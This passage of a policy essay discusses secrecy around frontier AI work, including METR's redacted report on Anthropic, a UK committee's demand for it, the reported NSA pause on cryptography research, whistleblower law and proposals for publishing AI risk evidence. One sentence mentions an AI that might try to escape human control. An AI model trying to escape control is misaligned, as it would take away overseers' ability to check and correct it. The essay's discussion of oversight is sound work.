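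A committee of Britain's House of Commons then asked for the full text. Anthropic refused in a December 4 letter from White, its head of UK and Ireland, who accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to check METR's work (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that a company could protect trade secrets and still show them to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11 (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

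Byrne could at least publish the refusal, and METR had secured the right to disclose whether the redactions mattered. Contractors on a classified program would need the government's permission to say even that. But a legislature has more power over its own government than over a foreign company. If a state program refused an American committee in the same way, the committee could cut the program's budget.

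### The NSA and the encryption research

The secrecy in 2026 also involved the government. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption (VandeHei 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The public learned of this in December.

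On December 2 the government warned that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. But the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief, 2026). The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. At first neither the agency nor the companies confirmed or denied the report (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026).

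On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods. Their statement did not mention a pause. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the administration and the companies had coordinated their messages to calm the public.

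VandeHei reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but it was unclear whether every company agreed. He also wrote that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed them down, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reports rest on unnamed sources, so the dispute remains open. Part of the disagreement may be over wording, because an agency could ask for a halt to one line of research without considering that slowing AI.

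If VandeHei is right, President Trump's officials were quietly holding back some AI models when he publicly refused to slow AI down in September. Because this was secret, voters could not credit him for the caution or object to it, and candidates could not debate it during the midterm elections. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers. There is no sign that the election was the reason for the secrecy.

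The companies also show that such secrecy need not cover a whole subject. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

If officials hide a danger and briefed legislators cannot talk about it, the public may depend on someone inside the program to report it. Intelligence agency employees can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

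The process can take longer when the complaint is about the president. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting head of the intelligence agencies held it back. The committees received it on September 25, more than six weeks after the officer filed it, and only after the press had reported that it existed.

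The law also might not cover a worried AI scientist's complaint. It applies to serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress, but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". If a scientist thought a training run had a 5% chance of ending in disaster and the director thought 0.1%, the director could call that a difference of opinion. Congress could close this gap by letting technical staff report any serious safety objection to a committee, whether or not anyone had broken a rule.

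The Manhattan Project's scientists had no such channel. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused public terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, and Truman probably never saw it.

People who go to the press instead risk prison under the Espionage Act. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program Wyden had been hinting at, under which the agency had collected Americans' phone records in bulk since 2001. The leak led Congress to end the bulk collection in 2015, fourteen years after it began. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013.

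Leaks may also miss the election at which they would matter most. The New York Times had a draft of its story on the warrantless wiretapping before the 2004 presidential election, but the administration asked it not to publish, and it held the story until December 2005. Not all leaks favor caution, either. Someone who wanted more money for an AGI program could leak an alarming estimate of China's progress, and officials could not easily correct it without revealing what they knew.

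### What a secret program could publish

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that companies and outside evaluators should publish the evidence behind their conclusions about risk. She points out that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. If an evaluator announces only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell whether the investigation was any good, and companies can choose friendly evaluators. Scientists outside the industry would also weigh speed against safety differently, because they have less to gain from going fast. Cotra accepts that some details must stay private. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

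A government AGI project could publish its total cost, as the American government has done for its main intelligence budget since 2007. It could also publish the number of serious incidents, the standard each model had to meet before launch, whether the model met it, and whether anyone had waived a test. None of this would help a rival train a better model, although a foreign government could learn something about how far the project had got.

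Preventing selective disclosure would require a separate rule. Congress could require the program to publish a summary of a model's safety results whenever an official announced what the model had achieved. A president could still keep both secret, but could no longer reveal only the achievement. The rule would be hard to enforce against a president, who could leak the achievement anonymously.

Some evidence about risk would be hard to publish in any form. A measurement of how much AI is speeding up AI research is among the most important safety findings, but publishing it would also show a rival which methods are worth copying. METR found it could not describe some of Anthropic's redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

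A short statement of what is missing is still useful in such cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that it had noted every company redaction that was important to its conclusions. In November METR had to disclose that most of its best evidence about Anthropic was missing. Readers could not see that evidence, but they knew how much of the conclusion they were taking on trust. For a classified program, someone outside the chain of command would need the clearance to read everything and the legal right to publish such a statement without the president's approval.
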